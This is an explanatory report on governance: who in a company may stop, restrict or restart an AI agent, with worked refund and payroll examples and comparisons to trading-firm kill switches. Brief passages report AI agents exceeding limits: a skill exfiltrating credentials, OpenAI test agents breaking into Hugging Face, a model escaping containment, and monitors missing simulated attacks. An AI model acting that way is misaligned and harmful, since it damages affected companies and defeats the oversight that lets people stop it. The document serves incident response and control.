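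Investigators have more to look for after an attack. In a post of 18 November, included in Releasebot's *CrowdStrike Release Notes* (2026), CrowdStrike describes a developer who asks a coding assistant to merge some code. The assistant uses a skill (an add-on that equips an agent for a task) that also reads sensitive data and sends it to an attacker. Removing the skill may disrupt the attack, but it does not deal with stolen credentials or malicious programs still running on the computer. The company has to find out what data left its systems, whether the attacker obtained credentials, and where else anyone used them.

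### Repairing the damage and restarting

OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. Containment means preventing further harm by any combination of halting, revoking and isolating. Recovery means repairing whatever the agent changed, which may take far longer than stopping it.

To fix the errors, the shop would first compare its orders with the payment system's records. The agent's own log is unreliable here, because an agent that mistook a successful payment for a failed one would have logged it as failed. Once staff have a list of wrong refunds, they can correct the orders and decide which customers to ask for the money back. They also have to answer the claims that arrived while the agent was off.

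For every agent in live use, OpenAI wants companies to write down who responds to an incident, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent can resume. It does not prescribe conditions for restarting, but its other advice suggests some. Responders should first find the cause, test the correction under realistic conditions, confirm that no delegated work from the incident is still active, and replace any credentials that an outsider may have seen. They should also inspect whatever the agent stores between tasks, because a harmful instruction can persist there and affect the restarted agent.

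To fix the agent's misreading of the returns policy, the shop could correct the agent's instructions and test a copy on Saturday's claims, without giving the copy access to payments. If the copy's decisions match those of experienced staff, a named manager could approve a restart, with the daily cap lowered to $10,000 in case the fault returns. The manager should expect a burst of legitimate refunds as the agent works through the backlog. In the totals, this burst may look just like the original fault.

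OpenAI also recommends that companies run drills before giving an agent broad autonomy. A drill can reveal problems that don't show up in a written plan, such as a payment system that keeps accepting tokens after an administrator has revoked them.

### How many companies can stop an agent

Most companies seem to lack at least some of these controls. Zorz reports on a NewCore survey of 214 leaders, which the platform Gather ran in November 2026. Two in three leaders could not cut off an agent in a single step, and at more than a quarter of the companies, agents already did most of their work without human approval.

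However, a single move is an odd standard. A company that followed Okta's procedure would fail it because the procedure has three steps, even if an administrator could complete them in two minutes. Another company's CISO could truthfully claim a one-step control if one button disabled an agent's identity, even though the agent's tokens might keep working for an hour. The number of steps matters mainly because each one may involve another system or administrator, and someone may forget it.

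The security company Kiteworks reported in its 2026 forecast that six in ten organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and that 55% could not isolate an AI system from the wider network. Frank Balonis, its CISO, cited these figures in TechInformed but did not give the number of respondents or define "quickly". For comparison, he cited a CrowdStrike estimate that criminal intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread beyond the first system they enter, and 27 seconds in the fastest case.

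Kiteworks also found that companies had invested more in watching agents than in stopping them. Between 56% and 59% had adopted measures such as continuous monitoring and human oversight. Balonis reports that 37% to 40% had adopted containment measures, including kill switches and network isolation. That range does not quite fit his other figure, that 55% of organisations cannot isolate an AI system, which implies that 45% can.

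Kiteworks sells controls over access to sensitive data, and Balonis argues that agents cannot get around such controls. The company therefore benefits if readers believe their own controls have a gap. Still, two surveys with different sponsors and questions both found that most of the companies surveyed lacked a quick or simple way to stop an agent. Neither measured whether the companies that reported having one had tested it.

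In NewCore's survey, companies that named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-move switch. Zorz notes that the survey cannot show which came first, and a well-organised company may do both. NewCore's chief executive recommends storing the owner's name with the agent's identity, in the system that issues and revokes its credentials, and following the rule "no owner, no credential". An administrator who had to shut the agent down would then know whom to call, though the owner might not answer outside working hours.

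## The view that the security team should be able to stop an agent without asking

If the refund agent goes wrong on a Saturday, the head of customer service may not answer the phone, but a large company often has an analyst on duty in its security operations centre, which watches for attacks day and night. Supporters of this view want that analyst to be able to stop the agent at once and tell the business owner afterwards.

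When a laptop shows signs of an intruder, a security analyst can typically already cut it off from the network without asking the user's manager. Frank Balonis, the CISO of Kiteworks, considers stopping agents part of the same duty. When one misbehaves, he writes in SecurityInfoWatch's *Why 62% of Organizations Still Cannot Scale AI Safely*, "I do not get to write a memo about it". He has to contain it and find out whether it touched regulated data. In TechInformed, he tells other CISOs that flagging an agent's behaviour for review on Monday does not count as stopping it. But he admits that agents often share accounts, in his own company and others, so investigators cannot always tell which agent to stop.

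Security staff may also have to act before anyone knows what is wrong. Clinton (2026), deputy CISO at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* that an agent drifting from its owner's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack", meaning harm by someone with legitimate access. Investigators can often tell the two apart eventually, but the claim is reasonable for the first few minutes. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were, and that OpenAI traced them to itself four days later. Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder and had no business owner to consult, but the case shows that security staff can act before they know the cause.

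Another argument is that security staff are not responsible for the revenue that a shutdown would interrupt. A manager whose targets depend on fast refunds has a reason to wait for more evidence before stopping an agent. However, a CISO whose superiors would blame them for a breach, but not for a day of lost sales, may stop agents too readily.

Finally, it takes time to settle who may act. If the analyst cuts off the refund agent's payments three minutes after the first wrong refund, the shop loses up to $9,000. Spending another 12 minutes finding a manager to approve the stop raises that to as much as $45,000.

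### Who argues for it, and what they sell

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. It says that effective incident response depends on "clearly defined authority to take disruptive actions", such as isolating computers or disabling applications. It also recommends running exercises to clarify who decides, and agreeing in advance how to respond when an agent's behaviour crosses a threshold. But it does not say that security staff should hold this authority, and a company could follow its advice by giving the authority to the business owner.

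Security vendors go further. *Netskope CEO Sanjay Beri* (Alspach, 2026) reports Beri's view that companies need their own kill switch because "nobody is going to come and save them". Beri wants controls that act "in milliseconds", but does not say who inside the company should decide. No analyst can act that fast, so his argument supports an automatic rule at least as well as it supports a security team. Ankur Shah, chief executive of the AI agent testing and protection company Straiker, told SecurityBrief US that "'open a ticket' is not an incident response plan". In its blog post *The Agentic Kill Switch* (Parth Shah, 2026), Straiker offers security teams a way to take agents offline in seconds. Slashdot quotes CrowdStrike's pitch to the same teams: "the ultimate human control over AI agents".

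These companies sell to security departments, so they gain if those departments control the off switch and its budget. Kiteworks sells data controls, and Clinton's post describes the off switch in an Anthropic product. Four of the research agenda's twelve authors also work for companies that sell AI security testing or tools for monitoring agents. They disclose that their recommendations could expand those markets, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

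Balonis and Clinton are more credible than the chief executives about what happens during an incident, because they help run security teams. But they are also arguing for more power for their own profession, and neither describes a real case in which a security team limited a loss by shutting down a company's own agent. The best-documented precedent for losses caused by delay comes from stock trading.

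### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described its failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers for its order router, a program that sends customers' orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, where a setting meant to turn on the new code turned on an abandoned function instead. This function no longer registered when an order was complete.

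When the market opened on 1 August, the server kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC fined it $12 million, and *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the losses had nearly bankrupted the firm.

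From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails naming the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit and could not block orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but none for the router.

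Technology staff then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. They had to understand the fault to repair the router, but they could have disconnected it knowing only that it was sending orders it should not send.

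The SEC concluded that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in such an incident and needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect". This strongly supports deciding in advance when to stop a system. It offers weaker support for giving the decision to a security team, because the SEC was referring to technology staff and did not find that anyone had wanted to disconnect the router but lacked permission.

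### The EU rule for trading firms

EU law now requires trading firms to prepare for such failures. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) has applied since 3 January 2018, and Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists Article 12 as still applicable. That article requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, a capability called "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, was responsible for each order.

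Article 2 of the regulation requires compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, to have at all times either direct access to the kill functionality or contact with the people who have it. A firm can therefore comply without letting compliance staff cancel anything themselves. Article 3 gives them enough authority to "challenge" the staff responsible for the algorithms, but not the right to overrule them.

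Other articles offer closer parallels to the security team's case. Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk team that does not report to the trader to monitor trading in real time. Alerts must arrive within five seconds. Firms must also test their out-of-hours contacts, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. Article 14 requires a policy on using the kill functionality and a way to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

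Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough to save Knight, because its router was completing trades and would have sent more orders. Article 15 fits the case better because it requires the system to disable itself after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

These rules still need supervision. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing for national supervisors because their practices had diverged in areas including governance and controls on orders before they reach the market.

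The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. An exchange can identify and cancel open orders, but an agent may already have sent emails, changed records and passed work to other software. A trading firm can calculate its financial exposure at any moment, but nobody has a similar measure for an agent that is corrupting customer files unnoticed. The regulation also requires compliance staff to understand in general terms how the firm's algorithms work, whereas a security analyst may know nothing about an agent that someone in sales built last week.

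Most companies also lack a comparable legal duty. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping.

### What a pre-approved stop would specify

A company can still borrow the central idea, which is to agree on the conditions before an incident. In a pre-approved stop, named staff may shut down or restrict an agent at once if those conditions are met. For the refund agent, the agreement might look like this:

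| Element | What the shop might agree | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Named roles | The security analyst on duty, with an on-call payments engineer as deputy | Someone with authority is always available |
| Triggers | More than 150 refunds in an hour, a request from an unfamiliar machine, or a supervisor's report of several wrong refunds | The analyst only has to check whether one has occurred |
| Scope | Revoke the agent's payment token and hold queued refunds, but let it answer questions about deliveries | Customers keep the services that are working |
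| Time limit | Four hours, after which a named executive must decide what happens next | A temporary measure does not become permanent by neglect |
| Notice | Call the head of customer service within ten minutes | Staff can take over urgent claims |
| Later review | Meet within two working days, with the business owner present | The shop can correct a bad trigger |

At full speed, the agent would pass the 150-refund threshold in just over five minutes, after paying out about $15,000. A lower threshold would catch the fault sooner but might also stop the agent on a busy day, such as the first working day after a holiday. The business owner is well placed to set the threshold because they know how many refunds to expect on busy days.

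The analyst's authority should expire after four hours, but the stop should remain in place. If the limit passes at night and the executive does not answer, the agent should stay restricted, just as a trading system under Article 15 stays off until someone turns it back on. The shop has to write its own rule for restarting, because none of the instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a system may resume.

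Clinton recommends mapping out three ways to stop an agent, each with a different scope, before anyone needs them. In Anthropic's Cowork product, an administrator can disable connections to outside systems for the whole company, withdraw access from one group, or block an agent from writing to one system.

A stop also has to cover other agents that could take over the work. In November 2025, Anthropic upgraded the model behind an agent that helps its staff respond to incidents, without changing the agent's tools, permissions or instructions. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any human arrived and asked a second agent to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, and Clinton reports no harm, but a stop that covered only the first agent would have left the second one working.

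For this reason, the agreement needs regular renewal. Lenny Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) offers a useful format, a written table of the authority a company grants its AI, with a named person answerable for that authority and an expiry date. The security leader owns the table, and each row needs a technical control or a manual check to enforce it. A company could add a column for who may withdraw the authority, and review the arrangements for stopping the agent whenever it renews the agent's permissions.

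### Whether security staff can judge the business consequences

The main objection is that an analyst who stops an attack on one process may cause a failure in another. Cerbos asks in *It's a dimmer switch, not a kill switch* whether a company can shut down an agent "without creating the next incident". For example, if an agent that helps to decide insurance claims starts to drift, stopping it creates a backlog while regulatory deadlines approach. Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*, reports a similar view from ServiceNow, which wants the response to depend on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports. The risk is real, although both companies sell software that supports this more selective approach.

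A pre-approved stop deals with much of this objection, because the business owner makes the difficult judgement beforehand. An insurer's claims manager could exclude urgent cases from the stop, or arrange for staff to take over the queue. An analyst on duty at three in the morning would not need to weigh a regulatory deadline against a possible data leak. Knight's experience also suggests that the analyst should be able to stop the agent but not repair or restart it. That work requires knowledge that a security team may not have, and even Knight's own technology staff got the repair wrong.

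Some dangers will not match any trigger. A company could let the analyst respond to these with steps that are easy to reverse, such as holding payments for 30 minutes while someone calls the business owner. A short hold would do little harm to most customers waiting for refunds, but pausing an agent that handles emergency medical requests could be unacceptable.

This still depends on the analyst seeing that something is wrong. An unwanted subscription renewal, for example, can pass every technical check, so the security team would have no reason to stop the agent.

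## The view that the business owner should decide

Supporters of this view would let the business owner decide because the manager accountable for a process knows what depends on it and whether her staff could do the work by hand for a day. The head of accounts payable, for example, would probably spot the unwanted renewal because she knows which contracts the company means to keep.

Suppose a company pays its 2,000 employees once a month and uses an agent to prepare the payroll. On payday the agent makes about 150 corrections, such as adding missing overtime, before the figures lock at noon. If its work proves unreliable, two clerks can redo it in three hours and 45 minutes, at 20 corrections an hour each. Stopping the agent at eight in the morning therefore does little harm, but stopping it at eleven leaves 110 corrections undone at noon. A security analyst would see the same fault in the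 logs at either hour, and might not know about the deadline.

The owner's staff may also be the only people who can recognise the fault. Digidai's *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* describes a payroll agent that "corrects" a pay change that was already right, because a retroactive update to a union rule had reached the system late. A payroll specialist who has approved dozens of useful corrections rejects this one and then finds two more like it. All of these corrections might look like routine work to a security tool.

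Supporters also argue that whoever is responsible for an agent's results should have the authority to shut it down. Exterro's *Who's Responsible When AI Acts on Its Own* holds that the business leader who uses an AI system must own the outcome and any harm it causes. A payroll manager who answers for both wrong payments and late wages has a reason to weigh one against the other, unlike an analyst who answers only for breaches. The payroll staff, rather than the analyst, also have to clean up after an unnecessary shutdown.

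General guidance on cyber incidents supports only part of this case. In the NIST publication *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise companies to consider operational, safety and privacy risks as well as security risks during an incident. But they suggest that senior leaders may decide whether to shut down critical services, and they treat business process owners as advisers with "valuable insights" into priorities.

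### Deloitte's three owners

Deloitte's 2026 model has three owners because, according to Deloitte, AI risk affects security, operations, data, compliance, suppliers and finance, and no single department can manage all of it. For the payroll agent, the business owner might be the payroll manager, the technical owner an engineer in the IT department, and the risk oversight owner a manager in the risk department.

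The company then draws up a decision-rights map setting out who may approve an agent's deployment, who may pause or limit the agent afterwards, and whom to consult or notify. The company also agrees in advance which actions need a person's approval, which can run automatically, and which events trigger a pause, an escalation or an investigation.

The CISO helps set the controls and escalation rules but does not own the business outcome. Deloitte also considers the security team well suited to testing these arrangements, since it already runs exercises for other incidents. The tests would cover events such as a compromised model or an unauthorised action by an agent, and Deloitte suggests metrics for them.

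Deloitte sells advice on this subject, and staff from its cyber-risk and consulting practices wrote the article. A model with three owners per use, a map and regular tests would create work for such consultants. The survey behind the article covered technology leaders, not the business managers who would take on the new duty. Deloitte offers no evidence that companies with this model stop agents sooner or make fewer mistakes.

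Deloitte wants the map to show who may pause an agent but does not say who that should be. A company could follow the advice fully and still give that authority to its security team.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which manages the identities of agents, requires each agent identity to have at least one "sponsor", a business representative who answers for its purpose. An "owner", which here means a technical administrator, is optional. A sponsor can disable the agent, and during a security incident may judge whether its behaviour is expected and authorise a suspension. According to Entradiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, Microsoft clarified in September that sponsors cannot turn an agent back on. A technical owner or an administrator has to do that.

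Other schemes give the business side less power. In the responsibility table of *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), the CISO is among those who carry out an emergency stop, and the business owner is only consulted. An "Intent Architect", who also defines the agent's objectives and the limits of its autonomy, is accountable for the stop. SiliconANGLE published a division of roles in which an "Escalation Lead" has the power to stop the agent and a different person approves its riskier actions.

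These schemes conflict less than they seem to, because several people can hold the right to stop the same agent. The harder questions are whether anyone may stop it against the business owner's wishes, and who may restart it.

### A decision-rights table for the payroll agent

The company in the example might fill in its map like this:

| Situation | Who may pause or restrict the agent | Consulted first | Informed | Who approves a restart |
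|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fault: the agent books overtime to the wrong department | Payroll manager | Engineer | Risk manager | Payroll manager |
| Suspected compromise: at 2 a.m. the agent starts reading every employee's bank details | Security analyst on duty | Nobody | Payroll manager, engineer and risk manager, at once | Payroll manager, after the CISO confirms that it is safe |
| Payment error on payday: at 11:30 a.m. the payroll manager finds 300 wrong amounts | Payroll manager for the agent, finance director for the whole payroll | Engineer and legal staff | CISO and risk manager | Payroll manager |
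| Owner unreachable: the engineer finds a fault and the payroll manager does not answer | Named deputy, or the risk manager after 15 minutes | Engineer | Payroll manager | Payroll manager or deputy |

Letting the business owner decide works best for routine faults. For example, if a payroll agent makes booking errors but the money still reaches the right people, and nobody is attacking the company, the payroll manager can judge whether to fix the bookings now or next week.

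When a compromise is suspected, the company can follow Deloitte's advice to agree on trigger events in advance, so that the security team already has approval to stop the agent. A healthcare company's CISO told Deloitte that a compromised system has to be contained "immediately", which leaves no time to find the payroll manager first. The manager may be able to explain afterwards that the agent always reads the bank details on the night before payday, in which case the analyst can lift the restriction within minutes.

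It can be hard to decide which row applies, because a fault and an attack can look alike at two in the morning. A payroll manager who believes the event is a fault could then claim the decision. Deloitte gives no rule for this. A sensible rule would be to treat the event as a compromise until somebody shows that it is not, since an overnight pause does little harm to the payroll.

Under this model, the payroll manager can decide whether to halt the agent on payday, but that authority may not be enough. Suppose the agent has set 300 employees' pay too low by an average of $200, or $60,000 in total. Halting the agent leaves the wrong amounts in the payroll, and two clerks can correct only 20 of them by noon. Halting the whole payroll delays the wages of 1,700 people whose pay is correct. The manager might reasonably let the run go ahead and send the missing $60,000 the next day. If the agent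 had instead replaced 300 employees' bank details with a thief's, she would want to stop the whole payroll.

Deciding whether to delay 2,000 people's wages requires the business owner's knowledge, but a delay may breach contracts and will anger staff. The decision probably belongs to someone more senior, as Nelson and colleagues suggest for critical services. A company therefore has to settle separately who may stop the agent and who may stop the process it serves. Digidai draws a similar distinction and warns that corrections people have already approved can still be processed after the agent is off.

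Deloitte's article does not cover what happens when the owner cannot be reached. Microsoft's product lets a company assign a group as sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. If the payroll manager and her two clerks formed such a group, any of them could disable the agent. The company would also need a rule for what happens if none of them answers, because without one the agent keeps running by default.

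### An owner who wants the agent to keep running

A payroll manager may have cut her team from six clerks to two when the company started using an agent. Shutting the agent down would suggest that she cut too many, so she has a reason to call a fault minor and wait. Holding her responsible for any harm helps only if she would face the consequences. If the agent leaks bank details, the employees bear much of the loss, and investigators may never trace the leak to payroll.

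Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, wants every trading algorithm to have assigned owners who are accountable for its use and performance, according to FinanceFeeds' *Kill switch controls, latency assessments, dedicated algorithmic trading policy*. But the owners' decisions are not final, because the PRA's *Risk Management and Other Systems and Controls functions* also calls for risk staff with the authority to "challenge and ultimately restrict" algorithmic trading.

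The British regulator, the PRA, also wants firms to assign ownership of the "kill-switch controls" (PRA, 2018), and its *Algorithm approval process* requires a person to step in before trading restarts.

Deloitte's risk oversight owner could have the same power over the payroll agent, though Deloitte does not say whether that person may overrule the business owner. The objection stands unless they may. In that case, the business owner makes the ordinary decisions but cannot veto a stop. Her supporters began with a stronger claim, but this one is much easier to defend.

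### Agents with no recorded owner

The business owner cannot decide whether to shut an agent down if nobody knows who the owner is. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey from January 2026, in which the Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals who mainly determines how agents sign in and what they can access. The most common answer was security (28%), followed by development or engineering (21%), IT (19%) and identity-management teams (9%). Another 9% reported no clear owner.

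Respondents were also asked who is held responsible when an agent does something unwanted. Only 18% named business or product owners, while 28% named security or IT, 25% named development or engineering, and 15% were unsure. In most of these organisations, then, technical teams control agents' access, and the business owner is rarely held responsible when something goes wrong. A company that adopted this view would usually have to change its practice.

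The survey has limits as evidence. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. The respondents all worked in IT or security, and business managers might have answered differently. Neither question was about who may stop an agent. The figure of 9% with no clear owner (about 20 respondents) also understates the problem, because a company can know which team sets its access rules without having named an owner for each agent.

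Ordinary staff have the same difficulty. A third of the 2,025 US and UK office workers in a 2025 survey by the software company Asana had no idea whom to contact about an AI problem, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

One reply is to make a named owner a condition of deployment. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* lists this first among the questions to ask before an agent goes live. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has a similar rule for government agencies. Its *Standard for accountability* requires them to keep a register with the name and email address of an accountable owner for each covered AI use, and to share the register with the DTA every six months. The owner must assess and monitor the system, but the standard does not expressly give the owner a right to stop it.

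People also change jobs. Microsoft offers an automatic task that transfers a departing sponsor's agents to that person's manager, and another that emails any co-sponsors. Each agent still has a sponsor on record, but the new sponsor may never have heard of it. The case for letting the business owner decide depends on the owner's knowledge of the process, and a manager who has just inherited many agents has little of that knowledge.

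None of this helps with unregistered agents, which most companies in the Alliance's other January survey had discovered. The security team is the only realistic choice to decide whether to shut those down. It may have to restrict an agent first and wait for complaints to learn what the agent was doing, at the risk of interrupting important work such as payroll.

### Agents that cross several departments

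The payroll agent takes working hours from the human resources (HR) system and sends payments through the finance system. The HR director and the finance director are each the business owner of part of this work. If the hours are wrong, the HR director may want to stop the agent while the finance director wants wages to go out on time.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, says that ownership "must be shared but not vague". The paper makes the business process owner accountable for the outcome, IT for stable and secure integration, and security and data-protection staff responsible for setting limits. This separates business from technical duties but does not settle disputes between business owners. Deloitte would resolve this by making one person accountable even when several departments are involved.

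However, the person on record may not be the one who decides. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose software records who may approve discounts, while staff rely on someone with no formal authority in the system. An agent set up from those records would follow the written policy but not the company's actual practice. A decision-rights map could contain the same error. Departments may also define "agent" differently, since 63% of Baron's respondents agreed that different teams described agents inconsistently. Calling the people on the map in a drill would expose some of these errors.

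The company could let each department restrict the agent's access to its own systems and leave the restart to the single accountable owner. The HR director could then block the agent from using the disputed hours, and finance could pay everyone based on the last approved hours. This works if the agent's tasks are separable. If they are not, any department can in effect stop the whole agent. If five departments each blocked it once a month, it would stop 60 times a year. Requiring all five to agree to a stop would avoid that, but the agent would then keep running until the last department agreed.

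## The view that stopping should be automatic, gradual or open to any worker

Security analysts and business owners need time to notice a fault and decide what to do, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. Three other proposals share the premise that no single executive should have to decide in the moment. Under automatic rules, software stops an agent that crosses a limit people set beforehand. Under graduated restriction, staff reduce the agent's permissions, speed or tools in steps, so nobody has to choose between leaving it alone and shutting it down. A worker's veto lets anyone who works with the agent stop it.

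### Automatic triggers

An automatic rule pairs a trigger with a response. Common triggers include spending limits, rate limits and policy violations, according to the technology publication TechTarget. A spending limit caps the cost of running the agent, which is mostly the provider's fee for the text its model reads and writes. A rate limit caps how often the agent may act. A policy violation is an action that breaks a written rule, such as refunding an order that is too old.

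The response to a malfunction is often a *circuit breaker*, software that cuts off the faulty part of the agent. A hard stop shuts down the whole agent, closes its connections and revokes its credentials.

The main argument for automatic rules is speed. PointGuard AI, which sells such controls, says circuit breakers limit damage "without requiring humans to react at machine speed". The research firm Gartner (2026) recommends them for agents at the highest of its four levels of autonomy, where people review only exceptions, logs and overall results.

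A stop is easiest to automate when it depends on a quantity that a computer can count, such as spending. Halamish and Tokarev's catalogue includes three $47,000 bills caused by loops. A $500 limit per task would probably have stopped those loops at about 1% of the cost, without anyone needing to understand them first.

Triggers that depend on interpretation are less reliable. Suppose a second AI model checks 10,000 harmless actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. If every flag halted the agent, the agent would stop ten times a day for no reason. Monitors also miss real problems. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. Those attacks were built to test the monitoring,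 so everyday faults may be easier to spot, but harm that a monitor misses won't trigger an automatic stop.

TechTarget recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with the system that can stop it. This is a sensible precaution, but it means an ordinary network fault can interrupt the agent's work.

### AAGATE and the limits OpenAI would set

Software can also set the severity of the response. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform in which each high-risk agent has a monitor that runs on a different model and re-evaluates its planned actions. The monitor sends alerts to another piece of software, the "Governing-Orchestrator Agent" (GOA). After a critical alert, the GOA blocks all the monitored agent's outgoing network traffic, which the paper calls a "millisecond kill-switch". For a lesser problem, the GOA may only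 track the issue and notify the owner.

The paper includes charts of who does each job ("responsible"), who answers for it ("accountable") and who only gives advice ("consulted"). Site reliability engineers, who keep live computer systems running, share some of the work with the GOA:

| Activity | Responsible | Accountable | Security team's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set approval points and kill-switch thresholds | GOA | Executive | Consulted |
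| Assess the incident and execute the kill switch | GOA and site reliability engineers | Nobody | Consulted |
| Quarantine an agent by restricting its network access | Site reliability engineers | GOA | Consulted |
| Restore service and verify the limits on harm | Site reliability engineers | Security team | Accountable |

An executive is therefore accountable for the thresholds and the security team for bringing the agent back, but nobody is accountable for the stop itself. This may be an oversight, because several other rows in the charts have no accountable role either. The quarantine row is stranger because it makes the GOA accountable, and software cannot answer to a board or be dismissed. If the stop takes milliseconds, the company can realistically consult the security team only when it writes the rule. Huang and colleagues present a prototype but do not report how often it stops an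 agent by mistake.

OpenAI is more cautious in its guide for CISOs. It would limit automated responses to "pre-approved, well-bounded containment actions" and leave material or ambiguous incidents to people. Under that rule, a company could automatically hold the refund agent's payments for 30 minutes after it passes 150 refunds in an hour, but a person would have to decide whether to halt the payroll agent at eleven on payday because a monitor flagged its corrections as unusual.

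OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule the company adopted for its own research after its agents broke into Hugging Face. When monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People still make the decision, but the default is to stop if they are undecided.

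A company could copy this rule with a shorter deadline. Thirty minutes would be too long for the refund agent, which can reach its $50,000 cap in 17 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

Axios reports that OpenAI wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully autonomous. By November it had automated at least one. Its training runs have no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The internet trigger should cause few false alarms, because a model in a closed environment has no legitimate reason to be online. Few companies could use the same trigger for a refund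 agent, which has to contact a payment system.

Automatic stops also need testing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed during an incident that September.

### Graduated restriction

Jonathan Chan, a former technology and security executive at Episource, told Cerbos that companies need "a dimmer switch" for agents. Staff would first take an agent that seemed faulty off the most sensitive systems. They could then make its access read-only, require approval for actions above a certain value, or limit it to a safe set of tools. They would restore its access if it turned out to be working properly, and otherwise keep reducing it until the agent could do nothing.

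The imaginary shop could restrict its refund agent like this, with each step added to the ones before it:

| Step | Most the agent can pay per minute without approval | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | $3,000 | Everything |
| Remove the tool for changing card details | $3,000 | Refunds to the card on file |
| Limit refunds to five a minute | $500 | The same refunds, more slowly |
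| Require approval above $20 | $100 | Small refunds, and larger ones after a check |
| Read-only access | $0 | Answers to customers' questions |
| Full halt | $0 | Nothing; staff handle every claim |

Gartner's levels of autonomy offer a simpler way to restrict an agent gradually. An agent that acts alone could drop to acting with approval, then to drafting actions for people to carry out, and finally to retrieving information. Gartner designed the levels for everyday governance, but it predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of gaps they discover only after an incident. Its analyst Shiva Varma blames companies for treating agents as either "locked down or fully trusted".

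Cerbos argues that a full stop can itself cause a compliance failure, because auditors expect some regulated processes to run continuously and leave a complete record. If an agent handles patient referrals, for example, halting it leaves patients waiting. But Cerbos does not name a rule that a shutdown has broken or a company that a regulator has punished for shutting down an agent. Deadlines generally bind the company rather than its agent, so the company could also meet them by having staff take over the referrals. The argument is therefore strongest where nobody can do the agent's work by hand. Regulation can also require an abrupt stop. An EU rule, for instance, makes trading systems disable themselves after too many repeated executions.

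Other vendors argue for narrower stops instead of weaker agents. MuleSoft, which belongs to Salesforce, says the right response is "rarely all or nothing". It says that on most platforms, operators can stop a faulty agent only by shutting down the software environment it runs in, which also stops every healthy agent there. Its own product can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. Arthur's *The Kill Switch* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that starts approving wrong refunds after a change to its instructions. The company wants to stop it within five minutes without disabling a payments agent that three other processes depend on.

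Cerbos, MuleSoft and Arthur sell software for controlling agents, as does ServiceNow, which makes a similar case. Their products are worth more if customers want fine control rather than just an off switch. The technical point still holds, because a company can withdraw an agent's permissions individually.

Graduated restriction lets harm continue while staff work through the steps. Suppose the refund agent is paying wrong claims at full speed, and the shop follows the order in the table, waiting ten minutes after each step to see whether it has worked. The agent could pay out $30,000 during the first wait, $5,000 during the second and $1,000 during the third. Removing the card tool protects customers from a thief but does not correct a misreading of the returns policy. Starting with read-only access would have saved the whole $36,000.

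Choosing the right step takes time because responders must first diagnose the incident. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) says that competent teams can contain an agent in minutes but need longer to decide what kind of incident they have. A written plan can lengthen the delay. One playbook, *When an AI agent causes harm*, allows four hours to respond to a medium-severity incident, a category that includes unauthorised access to data that has not left the company. In that time, an agent that reads ten records a second could read 144,000, and responders may not yet know whether any have left the company.

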